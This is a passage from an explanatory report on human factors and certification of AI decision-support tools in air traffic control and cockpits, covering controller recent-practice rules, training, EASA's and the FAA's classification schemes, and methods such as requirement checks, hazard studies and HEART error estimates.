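A controller's licence is tied to a place as well as a job. Under the European rules in EASA's *ATCO.B.001 Student air traffic controller licence*, controllers need a unit endorsement, which British controllers call a validation, for the particular sectors or positions they work. It lasts up to three years, and to renew it the controller must have worked a minimum number of hours, taken refresher training and passed an assessment. If a controller goes more than 90 days without working the position, the unit must apply a special procedure, such as extra training.

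Procter and Rouncefield report, without citing a source, that British controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation. The regulation, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, gives no number. It leaves the minimum to each unit's competence scheme, which the service provider writes and the authority approves. The CAA's *Air Traffic Controllers* (2024), guidance from the British regulator, also refers to the unit's scheme for the requirements on recent practice. Fourteen hours is therefore probably the figure at the units Procter and Rouncefield studied, not a national minimum. NATS's *ATC Staffing Resilience Plan* (2025) says that controllers whose main job is outside the operations room must work a minimum number of shifts each month, but doesn't give the number.

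### Do hours spent supervising an AI count?

The European rules count hours of "exercising the privileges" of the endorsement, which means providing the air traffic control service. A controller who is responsible for a sector while an AI system gives the instructions could arguably count every hour. The hours would then be a much weaker measure of competence than they are now.

Suppose a controller working 14 hours a month normally resolves six conflicts an hour, or 84 a month. If an AI system resolves 95% of them, the controller resolves about four. Those four are likely to be the hardest, and the controller will be out of practice on the easier conflicts that people learn from.

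Under existing rules, time spent supervising a trainee on live traffic can make up at most half of an instructor's required hours. The reason, according to SKYbrary, is that instructors are not practising their own controlling skills while they teach. An instructor probably stays more involved than someone supervising an AI system, because he or she has to follow the trainee's reasoning, explain mistakes and be ready to take over. Counting AI supervision for more than half of the required hours would therefore be hard to justify. A separate minimum for hours without the AI would be better, since it would measure the skill directly.

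The assessment has a similar weakness. EASA says assessors should judge practical skills in live traffic. If the AI is running normally that day, the assessor learns how well the controller works with it but not whether the controller could manage without it. Under the same guidance, assessors test how controllers handle abnormal situations in a simulator or an examination, and a unit could test unaided control that way too.

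More unaided practice would take staff time. According to NATS, recent-practice requirements already limit each controller to a small number of sectors. Refresher training and preparation for new equipment also take controllers away from operational duty. A provider that buys an AI system because it is short of controllers will be tempted to cut the practice they need to work without it if it fails.

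### What training for an AI tool should contain

Zingale and Woroch devote a section of their FAA handbook to training people to use imperfect tools. They drew on the research literature, studies of novices and workshops with six controllers, so their advice is a reasonable starting point but has not been tested as a syllabus. Procter and Rouncefield recommend training in an agent's limits, continued hands-on controlling and rotation between roles.

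Training should start with cases where the tool is known to fail. The user has to recognise these cases while busy, so a list such as "unreliable near storms" is not enough. The instructor could show two similar traffic pictures, one that the tool handles well and one that it gets wrong, and ask the trainee which is which and why. If the developers cannot find a visible difference, the trainee needs a check that works in both cases, such as looking for other traffic at the suggested level. The provider must update the training cases when the software changes.

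Users also need practice with wrong advice, because they may rarely see it at work. If a tool makes 20 suggestions an hour and one in 1,000 is wrong, a controller who works 14 hours a month will see a wrong one about every three and a half months. A simulator session can include several in an hour. The instructor should tell trainees that errors will be more common than in service, but should not tell them when to expect one. Deliberately adding errors to the live tool would be a mistake, because it would be dangerous and, as Bainbridge pointed out, operators would stop trusting the tool.

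Controllers need separate practice in taking over from an automated tool. Many exercises begin with light traffic that builds gradually, which lets the controller learn where each aircraft is. A takeover exercise should begin with a full sector that the tool has been managing, and the controller should have to find the most urgent problem before understanding the whole traffic situation.

Finally, users should work whole sessions without the tool, in traffic as heavy as they would face if it failed. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, with simulator practice where that was impossible. Controllers can most safely switch a tool off in live traffic during quiet periods, but these offer little practice for busy ones, so the heavy-traffic sessions belong in a simulator. Bainbridge also argued that trainers cannot simulate faults nobody has thought of and should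 therefore teach general problem-solving strategies. This may explain why the pilots who had practised a few instrument failures did no better on others.

### When training hides a design fault

Some approvals can justifiably depend on training, although EASA cautions in its cockpit guidance against using it as a substitute for good design. Any tool can fail, and users then need practised judgement that no display can give them. Under European guidance, for example, training can be part of the protection against losing radar. Training can also be in place long before a redesign is ready.

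Applicants can too easily offer training as the answer to almost any problem. If users misread a display, the applicant can promise to teach them to read it properly. Users then have to remember the lesson on a busy day two years later, and the service provider or airline has to keep paying for the refresher course.

Training is an acceptable remedy when users lack knowledge or practice and can apply what they learn in the time available. It works less well against limits that all people share. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Training controllers to watch an AI system more closely would not overcome this limit, but a reliable alarm might.

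An assessor can often tell whether training can fix a problem by comparing recently trained users with users whose next refresher course is almost due. If both groups cope, the effects of training appear to last. If only the recently trained group copes, training may still be an acceptable remedy if users practise more often. If recently trained users keep making the same mistake at the same point, the design is probably the cause.

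The assessor should also ask whether a small design change would make the lesson unnecessary, as it would for the diversion tool that ranked airports without showing how old its weather data was. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", and applicants should follow that advice even if users test well after training.

### A tool outage in heavy traffic

Suppose a provider introduces a tool that suggests levels and turns, then raises a sector's limit to 40 aircraft an hour. The provider wants controllers to be busy no more than 70% of the time, to leave some capacity for surprises. The figures below are invented.

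| Situation | Attention per aircraft | Share of time busy at 40 an hour | Aircraft an hour at 70% busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 60 seconds | 67% | 42 |
| Without it, in practice | 80 seconds | 89% | 31 |
| Without it, out of practice | 100 seconds | 111% | 25 |

Practice here raises the number of aircraft a controller can handle without the tool from about 25 to 31 an hour. It cannot make up the remaining shortfall of nine, because even a fully practised controller needs more time per aircraft without the tool. Training can restore lost skills, but not capacity that depended on the tool. It would not make up for losing the extra traffic capacity that DLR reported with its digital controller either.

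Suppose the tool fails when the sector is full, and neighbouring sectors need ten minutes to reduce the flow. The controller first spends two minutes checking the aircraft already there. With 40 aircraft an hour still arriving, a practised controller has about 650 seconds of work to do in those 600 seconds and ends up nearly a minute behind. One who is out of practice has almost 790 seconds of work and ends up about three minutes behind. An airliner at 480 knots covers 24 nautical miles in that time, nearly five times the usual minimum lateral separation. Controllers would deal with the most urgent conflicts first, so much of the delay would fall on routine requests, but someone out of practice may also be slower to see which conflicts are urgent.

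The skills controllers must keep depend on what the provider plans to do if the tool fails. The European rules make a similar distinction for radar failures. Controllers who only apply fallback measures need specific training, but those who would continue the service using procedural control, which keeps aircraft apart without radar, should hold and maintain a separate rating for it. By analogy, a provider that plans to reduce traffic after an outage should train its controllers to stabilise a full sector and hand aircraft on safely, while one that plans to keep the sector running without the tool should show that its controllers maintain the full skill.

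In this example, the assessor could accept training to close the gap between 25 and 31 aircraft, provided the unit's competence scheme requires regular unaided practice. To cover the gap between 31 and 40, the provider would need a lower traffic limit, an independent backup or a second controller who could step in within minutes. If the provider later cut the unaided sessions to save staff, the sustainable fallback rate would drop back to 25 and the safety case would need to change.

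## Do regulators treat an AI system as a teammate or a tool?

A provider can plan for an outage only if its controllers know which tasks the tool has been doing for them. Keeping track is harder when a system and its user can pass tasks back and forth as they work. EASA expects some AI systems to do this and calls it human-AI teaming. The FAA wants designers, pilots and operators to avoid the word "teaming" because it considers automation a tool. The two agencies would ask for much the same evidence for most of today's decision support tools, but they could differ considerably over a system that talks to its users, challenges their decisions and takes over tasks.

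### EASA's levels

EASA describes its scheme in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024), the second issue of its concept paper on AI. The paper sets out what EASA expects to require of applicants but is not binding. It covers both airborne and ground systems, provided the model stops learning before the system is approved. EASA starts from the four stages of automation that Parasuraman and colleagues proposed and adds a measure of authority, meaning the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

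| Level | What the AI system does | User's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | A conflict probe that analyses climb profiles |
| 1B | Helps the user choose an action | Full | An assistant that suggests the best diversion |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under the user's direction | Full | Automatic configuration of an aircraft for landing |
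| 2B | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Decides and acts, while the user can step in after an alert | Limited | A fleet of drones with one supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | A fully autonomous flight |

The applicant gives the whole system one level, based on the most it can do, and chooses the higher level when in doubt. The level does not measure danger, so a safety-critical Level 1A display may need more rigorous software evidence than a less critical Level 2A function.

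Decision support belongs in Level 1, because the user still makes the decision. Level 1A covers tools that give users a problem to solve, and Level 1B covers tools that give them a solution to check. From 1B upwards, EASA wants the system to explain its outputs. It sees no need for new human factors guidance at 1A, because it expects these tools to have no effect on how people work.

That expectation is too optimistic, because Metzger and Parasuraman's conflict aid and the SafeOPS go-around predictor would both fall under 1A, and both changed what controllers did. Existing human factors rules may be enough for such tools, but an applicant should not assume that an alert leaves the user's job unchanged.

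### Cooperation and collaboration

EASA calls Level 2A "cooperation" and Level 2B "collaboration". In cooperation, the system helps users reach their own goals, follows a division of tasks that the designers fixed in advance, and reports what it has done. In collaboration, the user and the system pursue a shared goal, maintain a common picture of the situation, and can reassign tasks as they go.

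EASA gives the example of a descent in which the AI system manages speed with the throttles and airbrakes while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim. Only one of them can handle a given task at a time, so the pilot leaves the throttles alone. This is cooperation if the designers fixed that division for every descent, and collaboration if the pilot and the system can change it during the descent.

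Real systems do not always fall on one side of this line. EASA's paper includes an automatic taxi system that Boeing has been developing. It listens to ground control's instructions and plans a route. Once the crew confirms the route, the system steers the aircraft to the gate. The division of tasks is fixed, which suggests Level 2A. But the system reads the clearance back to ground control without waiting for the crew's approval, so it has some authority of its own, which suggests Level 2B.

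The paper classifies the system as 2A (cooperation) because most of its features fit that level, but EASA says to use the highest level that a system reaches. This matters because EASA wrote its teaming objectives mainly for collaboration. DLR's digital controller would be just as hard to classify. A fixed altitude boundary separates its flights from the human controller's, which looks like cooperation, but the digital controller instructs aircraft without the human's approval.

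### What EASA would ask of a virtual co-pilot

EASA knew of no compelling Level 2 example outside research, so a task force of its scientific committee invented one, called Proxima. It is a virtual co-pilot for single-pilot airliners that can handle the radio, enter routes in the flight management system, lower the landing gear and diagnose failures. It also uses cameras and sensors to estimate the pilot's workload and detect incapacitation. In EASA's scenario, the autopilot fails during a descent towards Frankfurt. The pilot decides to fly the rest of the approach by hand, while Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot and takes on other tasks.

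The human factors chapter of the concept paper has ten objectives on explaining outputs to users and 34 on teaming, interaction, errors and failures. Explanations must come at a useful time and help the user judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. Proxima would have to notify the pilot before it lowered the gear, because lowering the gear changes how the aircraft performs. If the pilot was flying by hand, the message would have to be short, and further detail could wait until the pilot asked. EASA also counts training as a form of explanation, since a pilot who knows how the system works can often infer why it acted.

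Each explanation must also be valid, but EASA suggests no method for showing this. The gap is serious because a clear and plausible explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its output, and the pilot would have no way to tell.

The teaming objectives call for a system that can disagree with its user. In complex but normal situations, it should "identify a suboptimal strategy and propose through argumentation an improved solution". After a failure, it should share its diagnosis, a way to resolve the problem and the likely consequences. It should also "detect poor decision-making by the end user in a time-critical situation" and alert and assist the user. If the pilot approaching Frankfurt came in too fast, Proxima would have to recognise that continuing was a mistake and propose a go-around in time for the pilot to act.

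Such challenges could make decisions worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots make 1,000 time-critical decisions, 20 of them bad. Proxima challenges 18 of the bad decisions and 49 of the 980 good ones. If pilots accept 80% of the justified challenges, they correct about 14 bad decisions. If they also accept 30% of the unjustified challenges and make a worse choice each time, they spoil about 15 good decisions. The feature would then do slightly more harm than good. EASA's objective requires only the ability to detect poor decisions, so an applicant could meet its wording without measuring whether the challenges correct more decisions than they spoil.

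Proxima would also need to keep its picture of the situation consistent with the pilot's. EASA calls the system's picture a "situation representation", to avoid personifying AI. The shared picture should reflect the user's, and the system should be able to change its own at the user's request. This can conflict with detecting poor decisions. If the pilot has lined up with the wrong runway, a system that adopts the pilot's picture will find no error to warn about. It would need to keep an independent estimate of the situation and show the pilot where that estimate differs from the pilot's picture.

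Nearly half of the 34 objectives concern speech, gestures and other ways of interacting. Proxima should acknowledge what the pilot has asked for and look for signs of misunderstanding, such as repeated requests or an unexpected control input. It should stay silent while the pilot talks to a controller, unless it has something more urgent to report. A fixed vocabulary would reduce misunderstandings but give the pilot more to remember. If noise or stress in the pilot's voice makes speech unreliable, Proxima should switch to another channel. It should also explain its capabilities and limitations, because human-like speech can lead people to expect too much.

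EASA expects AI systems to introduce new kinds of error. A pilot may omit a radio call because they believe Proxima is making it, or accept a wrong output without checking. EASA thinks errors of commission will become more likely from Level 1B to 2A and again from 2A to 2B. It proposes "human-AI resource management", modelled on the training that teaches crews to use colleagues, equipment and procedures well. The applicant should make clear who has which task, help users detect and correct their mistakes, and show in trials that the system's picture of the situation matches the user's. The demand for trials is stronger than most of the other objectives because the applicant has to study the pilot and the system together.

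If the system fails, it should diagnose the failure, propose a solution, help carry it out, and tell the user that it keeps a log for later analysis. Proxima could do this if it lost a microphone, but it would be much harder if the model gave wrong advice with high confidence, because there may be no internal sign of a fault. Elsewhere in the paper, EASA suggests monitoring the outputs and reverting to a conventional backup, or letting the user switch the AI function off. But a lone pilot who switched Proxima off while flying by hand would also have to take over the radio, navigation and checklists.

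EASA would not approve Proxima soon in any case. For now it will accept machine learning only in components below the two most demanding assurance levels, and a system that replaces the second pilot would probably have to meet one of those levels. EASA's study of reduced crews also found that single-pilot flights could not be justified with today's cockpits.

### From guidance to proposed rules

In November 2025, EASA began turning its guidance into rules by publishing a proposal for consultation, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the consultation was to last three months and that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2.

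The proposal responds to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The people who oversee such a system must be able to override or stop it, and to remain aware of automation bias. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that EU rule-makers must take these requirements into account when writing aviation rules for AI safety components. EASA wants the resulting framework to cover the domains Article 108 identifies and to be ready for use in others later.

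EASA's statements suggest that the proposal keeps much of the concept paper's approach. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that the proposal classifies systems by authority, requires explainability and human oversight, initially limits how critical an AI system may be, and rules out AI that keeps learning in service. The biggest change is in the guidance's form, which becomes a generic set of specifications for every aviation sector.

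In slides about the proposal, EASA also appears to move over-reliance from the ethics objectives to the human factors ones. This is sensible because over-reliance can be measured in a trial with users but only discussed in an ethics review. Another set of EASA slides includes the objective that a Level 2 system should not create attachment, encourage addictive behaviour or manipulate its user. Such an objective would be out of place for a conflict alert. EASA evidently takes seriously the risk that people will respond to some of these systems as they would to a companion.

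The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that humans should remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that could grant AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. This is an objection to Level 2B, where the user has only partial authority. Taken literally, it would also exclude an AI system that flew a collision-avoidance manoeuvre without waiting for the crew, as some Airbus autopilots already do with conventional software.

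The association set out its wider position with IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, in *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025). The two bodies accept that AI can strengthen decision-making and data analysis but insist that it must support pilots rather than replace them. They also want training to preserve pilots' core skills.

The training companies that spoke to Halldale were more concerned with preparing for the rules. CAE, which trains pilots and builds simulators, described the framework as a way to make AI systems meet safety expectations by design. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, advised schools to focus on Level 1 for now. He said EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. If he is right, recommendation tools will reach users long before virtual co-pilots, and the rules for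 Level 1B will matter most.

The rules are not yet final. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and mentioned neither a final text nor the second proposal planned for that year. The conference paper also listed a new Level 0, for automated information processing with no direct user and no link to decisions. EASA (2026) consulted until August on a third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more AI techniques, including reinforcement learning.

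The second proposal is important for air traffic control because it is supposed to connect the generic framework to the rules of each domain. EASA lists the regulations on aircrew, controller licensing and air traffic management among those affected. Until the proposal becomes law, the AI objectives have no equivalent of 25.1302 to build on in the control room. EASA acknowledged this gap in the 2024 concept paper.

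### The FAA's tool

The FAA warned against personifying AI in its 2024 roadmap and again in its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025). "Automation is a tool, not a person," the agency writes. It argues that personification can mislead people about what a system can do, and it names "teaming" and "assistant" as terms to avoid.

The framework classifies each automated task instead of giving the whole system a level. It has four categories:

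- **Assistive** automation helps the pilot perform a task but cannot perform it alone.
- **Supervised** automation performs the task while the pilot monitors it and can correct it or take over.
- **Alternative** automation performs the task without supervision, but may not work in all conditions, so the pilot sometimes has to do it.
- **Autonomous** automation performs the task in all conditions, and the pilot has no means of doing it.

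This makes Boeing's taxi system easier to describe, because nobody has to decide whether an automatic readback moves the whole system up a level. Steering and reading back clearances are separate tasks, and both are supervised because the crew monitors them and can intervene.

But a list of tasks can hide problems that arise from their combination. The FAA notes that the combined complexity of all the automated tasks can become a significant risk, because the pilot has to predict what the systems will do in time to intervene. It does not explain how to assess that risk. The assistive category is also very broad, since it would cover both a display that highlights a conflict and a tool that recommends a turn. EASA's division between 1A and 1B captures that difference better.

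The FAA's categories are more useful for deciding which skills pilots must keep. With supervised or alternative automation, the pilot may have to take over and needs the skill to do so. Alternative automation is especially demanding because the pilot may perform the task only in conditions the automation cannot handle. The FAA concedes that no method yet exists to determine which knowledge and skills pilots no longer need.

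The framework applies only to aircraft. The nearest counterpart for ground systems is the agency-sponsored guidance by Smith and colleagues, which covers tools for maintenance technicians and air traffic staff. Its intended readers include programme managers, systems engineers and AI developers as well as human factors specialists. This range is sensible because the people who buy and build a tool settle much of its design before any controller tries it.

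The agencies also differ in how much they want to change the rules. EASA proposes a new framework for AI across aviation. The FAA prefers to use existing regulations where possible, change them slightly where necessary, and let applicants develop their own concepts. This should cause less disruption, but it relies on authorities noticing when an old rule no longer covers what a new system does, which they failed to do with MCAS.

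### What the disagreement is about

The case for new requirements rests on abilities that conventional equipment lacks. An autopilot has modes, but it does not infer the pilot's plan, argue for a different one or negotiate over tasks. A system with these abilities can work as designed and still leave the pilot mistaken about who is handling the radio. Neither software tests nor a check that the display is legible would reveal this problem.

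Supporters of the established principles can reply that pilots have long lost track of what their automation is doing, and that the FAA already lists complex modes among the hazards of existing aircraft. The cockpit human factors rule requires equipment to behave predictably and let pilots intervene. A system that changed the division of tasks without the pilot noticing would arguably fail that rule, whether or not regulators called it a teammate.

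They could also question whether tasks should move between pilot and system at all. The FAA advises designers to reduce the variety of modes, settings and combinations that pilots have to manage. A Level 2B system adds to that variety because the pilot has to keep track of every possible division of tasks. The regulators therefore disagree about design as well as vocabulary, and the FAA's preference for simplicity seems the safer starting point for safety-critical tasks. But if a manufacturer does build a system that negotiates, the old rule gives little guidance on how often it may misunderstand the pilot or when it should stop negotiating. EASA at least identifies those questions in its objectives.

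Critics worry that calling a system part of a team suggests it shares the blame when something goes wrong. EASA insists that the user remains accountable at Level 2, as under current practice. But at Level 2B, EASA also lets the system make some decisions without the user's approval. The pilot would then be accountable for decisions he or she did not make, the mismatch that Neogi and colleagues described.

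The FAA divides responsibility more clearly. The manufacturer is responsible for designing a system that is safe given how pilots can be expected to behave, and the pilot is responsible for conducting the flight safely. Yet calling the system a tool does not remove the mismatch, because supervised automation can also act before the pilot has approved anything. Nobody called MCAS a teammate, but its design relied on pilots to correct its actions within seconds.

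The claim that personification misleads users is plausible, but the FAA cites no experiment to support it. The small Swedish trial that varied the supposed source of advice found no visible effect on acceptance, but it tested only the label, not a system that spoke and behaved like a colleague. The FAA warns against the word "assistant", though it has a category called "assistive". EASA seems to share some of the FAA's concern, since it avoids the term "situation awareness" for machines and has objectives on human-like speech and attachment.

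### One diversion tool, two sets of evidence

HAIKU's prototype for choosing a new destination shows how much this disagreement would matter in practice. In a basic version, the tool ranks the available airports, and the crew chooses one and loads the route. EASA would put this version at Level 1B, and the FAA would call it assistive.

Both agencies could examine this version under 25.1302. They would check whether the crew can understand the ranking, notice an outdated weather report and recover from a poor choice. EASA would also expect evidence that the explanation helps the crew judge the suggestion. The FAA's framework does not separately require explanations, but the agency expects designers to consider what the system can and cannot do and how the pilot will interact with it. An applicant could use largely the same simulator sessions for both agencies.

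If the manufacturer then added speech and let the tool follow the crew's plan, object to it, load the route and request that route from controllers, EASA would probably move the tool to Level 2B. The FAA would classify each task separately, so comparing airports might remain assistive while loading the route became supervised. The FAA has set no tests for such a tool, so the FAA column below is inferred from the agency's principles.

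| Question | Evidence EASA would seek | Evidence the FAA would probably seek |
|---|---|---|
| Who does what? | Crews know the current division of tasks, even after it changes | Crews can monitor each supervised task and take it over |
| Does the crew understand the tool? | The tool's picture of the situation matches the crew's | Crews do not credit the tool with knowledge it lacks |
| What if they disagree? | The tool proposes an alternative, gives reasons and accepts a rejection | Crews can overrule the tool without much extra work |
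| What if the crew is busy? | The tool changes how and when it communicates | The tool does not add to workload when demands are highest |
| What if the tool fails? | The tool reports the failure and helps the crew deal with it | Crews recognise the failure and still have the skills to continue |

Now suppose a passenger has a heart attack. The tool recommends airport A because of its long runway and good connections. The captain prefers airport B, which is close to a cardiac hospital. The tool has no data on hospitals, so it advises against B and gives its reasons for A.

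An evaluator working from EASA's objectives might be satisfied if the tool explained its ranking, accepted the captain's refusal and loaded the route to B. But if four of ten crews gave in and flew to A because they assumed the tool had taken the hospital into account, the manufacturer would have the problem the FAA warns about. The crews would have believed the tool knew what a colleague would know because it talked with them like one.

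The reverse can also happen. Every crew might understand that the tool does not take hospitals into account and overrule it easily, but some might then assume it had already requested the new route from the controller, when that task had passed back to them. Checking each task separately could miss this error, because both the crew and the tool can make the request. EASA's questions about the changing division of tasks would be more likely to expose it.

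A manufacturer seeking approval from both agencies could look for both errors in the same trial. It could also test the FAA's claim about language at little extra cost, by teaching half the crews in training that the system is a teammate and the other half that it is a planning tool. All the crews would fly with identical software. If more of the first group gave in over the hospital, the FAA would have evidence for its advice on wording.

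## What evidence can show that the person and the system are safe together?

A trial with twenty crews might show that pilots defer more readily to a system they have learned to call a teammate, but it could not show that pilots and the system will stay safe together over millions of flights. Applicants can also use checks against requirements, estimates of human error and in-service records. British researchers have recently given AI agents the practical exam that trainee controllers take. With all of these methods, the hardest thing to establish is how often a busy user will catch the tool's mistakes.

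### Checking a design against requirements

Barry Kirwan, a human factors specialist at EUROCONTROL, collected 165 requirements for AI systems that work with pilots and controllers in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. Each is a question for the design team, such as whether the user can override the system. They cover eight areas:

- human-centred design
- roles and responsibilities
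- sense-making, which includes explanations and whether the user and the system have a consistent picture of the situation
- communication
- teamworking
- errors and failures
- competencies and training
- the organisation's readiness to use the system

EASA's guidance also includes 51 of the requirements. Many of the others cover matters a regulator would not normally ask about, such as how the system will affect staffing and whether users will accept it.

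Between December 2023 and January 2025, the teams behind three HAIKU prototypes answered the questions, typically in a day each. One prototype was the diversion tool. Another helps a lone pilot recover from a startling event, such as a lightning strike, by pointing out which instruments to look at. The review of this startle aid raised 27 issues, including how the display should show whether the aid was on and whether its cues might interfere with other alerts in an emergency. The best reason to check requirements early is that designers can fix such problems easily in a prototype.

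The third prototype was a tower assistant that proposes the landing and take-off order at a single-runway airport. Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) published some of the team's answers to an earlier version of the list in *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. One question was whether the system makes clear that it has resolved the problem behind an alert. The team answered yes, because arrows on the display marked the change of order, but noted in the same answer that some participants in the first simulation had missed the arrows.

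The team counted the requirement as met because the feature existed, but the simulation suggested that the feature did not always work. The result of a requirement check depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers answer, and the people who know the design best have an interest in its success. The number of requirements met is also a poor measure of safety, because one unmet requirement may matter more than fifty that are met.

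### A staged assessment of the tower assistant

A check like this is more useful as one step in a longer assessment. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij developed such an assessment, largely at NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, and describe it in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (2026). Like SESAR's, their assessment starts early and follows a design as it matures, but it also covers areas such as security, legal liability and environmental effects.

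The framework tracks maturity on two nine-level scales, one for the technology and one for its readiness for human users. At each stage, the assessors describe the whole operation, list the conditions that could vary and build scenarios in which those conditions cause problems. They then rate the design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in up to ten areas. If the assessors cannot tell from the evidence which rating is right, they show more than one, which is useful because a single rating would hide their uncertainty.

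Stroeve and colleagues tried the framework on the tower assistant, which was built for Alicante in Spain. The assistant estimates when each arriving aircraft will land and changes the landing order if, for example, one is approaching too fast. The change blinks on the controller's display for ten seconds. The new order then stays on the display without the controller having to press anything to accept it.

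This saves work but makes distraction more dangerous. In one scenario, an arriving aircraft is first in the order and a departing one is second. The assistant wrongly estimates that the departing aircraft has time to go first and swaps them. The controller is looking at something near the runway and misses the blinking. The controller then turns back to the display, follows the order it shows and clears the departing aircraft for take-off, a little late. The arriving crew has to go around to avoid a collision. Such an estimate could well be wrong in an unusual wind, since the model learned from about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic.

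Stroeve and colleagues report a one-day hazard study in which six people, including three tower controllers, worked through the assistant's steps and asked what would happen if each went wrong. The group judged a false alert more serious than a missing one. If the assistant failed to detect a fast aircraft, they thought controllers would reorder the traffic themselves, though perhaps a little late. They thought a false alert could lead controllers to put aircraft in a dangerous order. Research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that controllers would cope so well when an alert is missing, but the group did recommend testing whether controllers could detect the assistant's errors.

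By then Kirwan's list had grown to 180 requirements, and the team checked the 95 that suited the assistant's type and maturity. For example, the assistant did not show how uncertain its estimates were, so the team suggested including that uncertainty in its explanations.

In spring 2025, eight controllers tried the assistant one at a time in a full tower simulator, with up to 40 arrivals and departures an hour. They liked it as an extra safety net and found its explanations clear, but some wanted more time to react. The simulation did not test whether they would notice a wrong order, although the hazard study had already recommended testing this.

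Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge the gap and list undetected errors as a possible cause of a runway incursion, in which an aircraft is on the runway when it should not be. They still ruled out an "unacceptable" safety rating at this stage, based on results they describe as illustrative. That seems premature because nobody had tested the controllers' main protection against the assistant's errors.

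The effort each method requires helps explain why such a gap can survive so many checks. The hazard study and the requirement check each took six or seven people one day. The simulation took eight people about 90 days, including preparation and analysis. A project can therefore complete several of the shorter assessments with a small fraction of the effort a simulation requires, and the resulting file will look thorough.

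The framework also needs more testing. Kirwan developed the requirements and helped write the framework, so a trial by an unconnected team would be better evidence. Stroeve and colleagues say they have not compared the framework with other approaches or used quantitative methods. For now, it is good for finding questions and showing which remain open, but an authority cannot use it to estimate how often a controller will miss a wrong order.

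### Estimating human error

Human reliability analysis is an attempt to quantify how often people will make a particular mistake. Analysts in industries such as nuclear power, rail and aviation have used one well-known method, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), for decades.

The analyst chooses the generic type of task that best matches the real one, which gives a nominal error probability. The analyst then lists the adverse conditions that apply. Each has a maximum effect, E, which is the most by which it can multiply the probability, and the analyst judges how strongly it applies on a scale, s, from 0 to 1:

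error probability = nominal probability × [(E₁ − 1) × s₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × s₂ + 1] × …

If a condition is absent, s is 0 and its bracket equals 1, so the probability does not change. If the condition applies fully, the bracket equals E. The maximum effects range from 17 for an unfamiliar situation to about 1.2 for ill health.

Suppose a tower controller has to check a proposed order before following it, and the nominal probability of missing an error is 0.003. The controller is short of time, a condition with a maximum effect of 11, and the analyst judges its strength to be 0.3:

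0.003 × [(11 − 1) × 0.3 + 1] = 0.003 × 4 = 0.012

The controller would miss about one error in 83, or 0.012. But another analyst could reasonably choose a strength of 0.1 and get 0.006, or 0.6 and get 0.021, and the calculation would not show which strength was right.

Multiplying the effects of the conditions is also a strong assumption. If the situation is also unfamiliar to the controller, again at strength 0.3, the estimated probability rises from 0.012 to about 0.07. This may count the same difficulty twice if the controller is short of time because the situation is unfamiliar. With the three largest maximum effects (17, 11 and 10) at full strength, the formula gives 5.6. A probability can't exceed 1, so the analyst has to cap the result there.

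HEART is more useful for comparing designs. If showing the assistant's proposals earlier reduced the strength of the time pressure from 0.3 to 0.1, the estimated error probability would halve, whatever its nominal value. An analyst could use such comparisons to decide which condition to improve first.

A rough estimate can also expose an unrealistic assumption. Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS implied that at most about one crew in 10,000 would mishandle a malfunction. The example's 0.012 is 120 times as high, and even the nominal 0.003 is 30 times. Those values are for a different task, so they could not prove the rating wrong, but a reviewer would have had good reason to ask for evidence.

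EUROCONTROL developed a version for air traffic control called Controller Action Reliability Assessment (CARA). It keeps the formula but uses controllers' tasks, such as monitoring for conflicts and giving instructions. These match the work better, but the analyst still has to judge how strongly each condition applies.

The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, writes that many conventional methods of human reliability analysis were developed without a strong data basis. This criticism is significant because the nuclear industry has long relied on these methods. In response, the NRC has developed newer methods and a separate collection of data to support them.

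Even good data from older equipment may not apply to AI tools. According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, analysts cannot yet predict when a particular AI system is likely to fail, and they know little about how people fail when they work with one. Kirwan calls "complacency" a catch-all term because nobody can tell from a design when users will become complacent. He asks how an authority could certify a safety-critical system if its users are likely to be complacent and the AI can fail.

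HEART multiplies the nominal probability of an error by up to 4 when people misjudge a risk, which would raise a probability of 0.003 to 0.012. Yet in the experiment with the false engine-fire message, every pilot who received the message shut down the engine. Fire warnings are an unusual case, but the result suggests that a convincing wrong output can make an error almost certain rather than a few times more likely.

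Other critics object to the focus on one person's error. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error*, a 2021 review, concludes that researchers need to look beyond individual error to failures of the whole system. If a controller misses a wrong order, the causes may include the silent acceptance of changes, a late explanation and the simulated training data. HEART can treat some of these as adverse conditions, but it still produces the probability that one person errs, which may draw attention away from the design decisions behind the error.

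An error probability also leaves out the problems that people solve. Neogi and colleagues cite research on major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions contributed to 55% of them, and in more than 45% of those cases the crew had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. If a new tool weakened pilots' ability to improvise without changing how often they make routine slips, an analysis based on slips alone would miss the harm.

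### How much can a simulation prove?

Human-in-the-loop simulation replaces the analyst's judgement with observations of real users. It provides the strongest evidence available before a tool enters service, but its samples are small.

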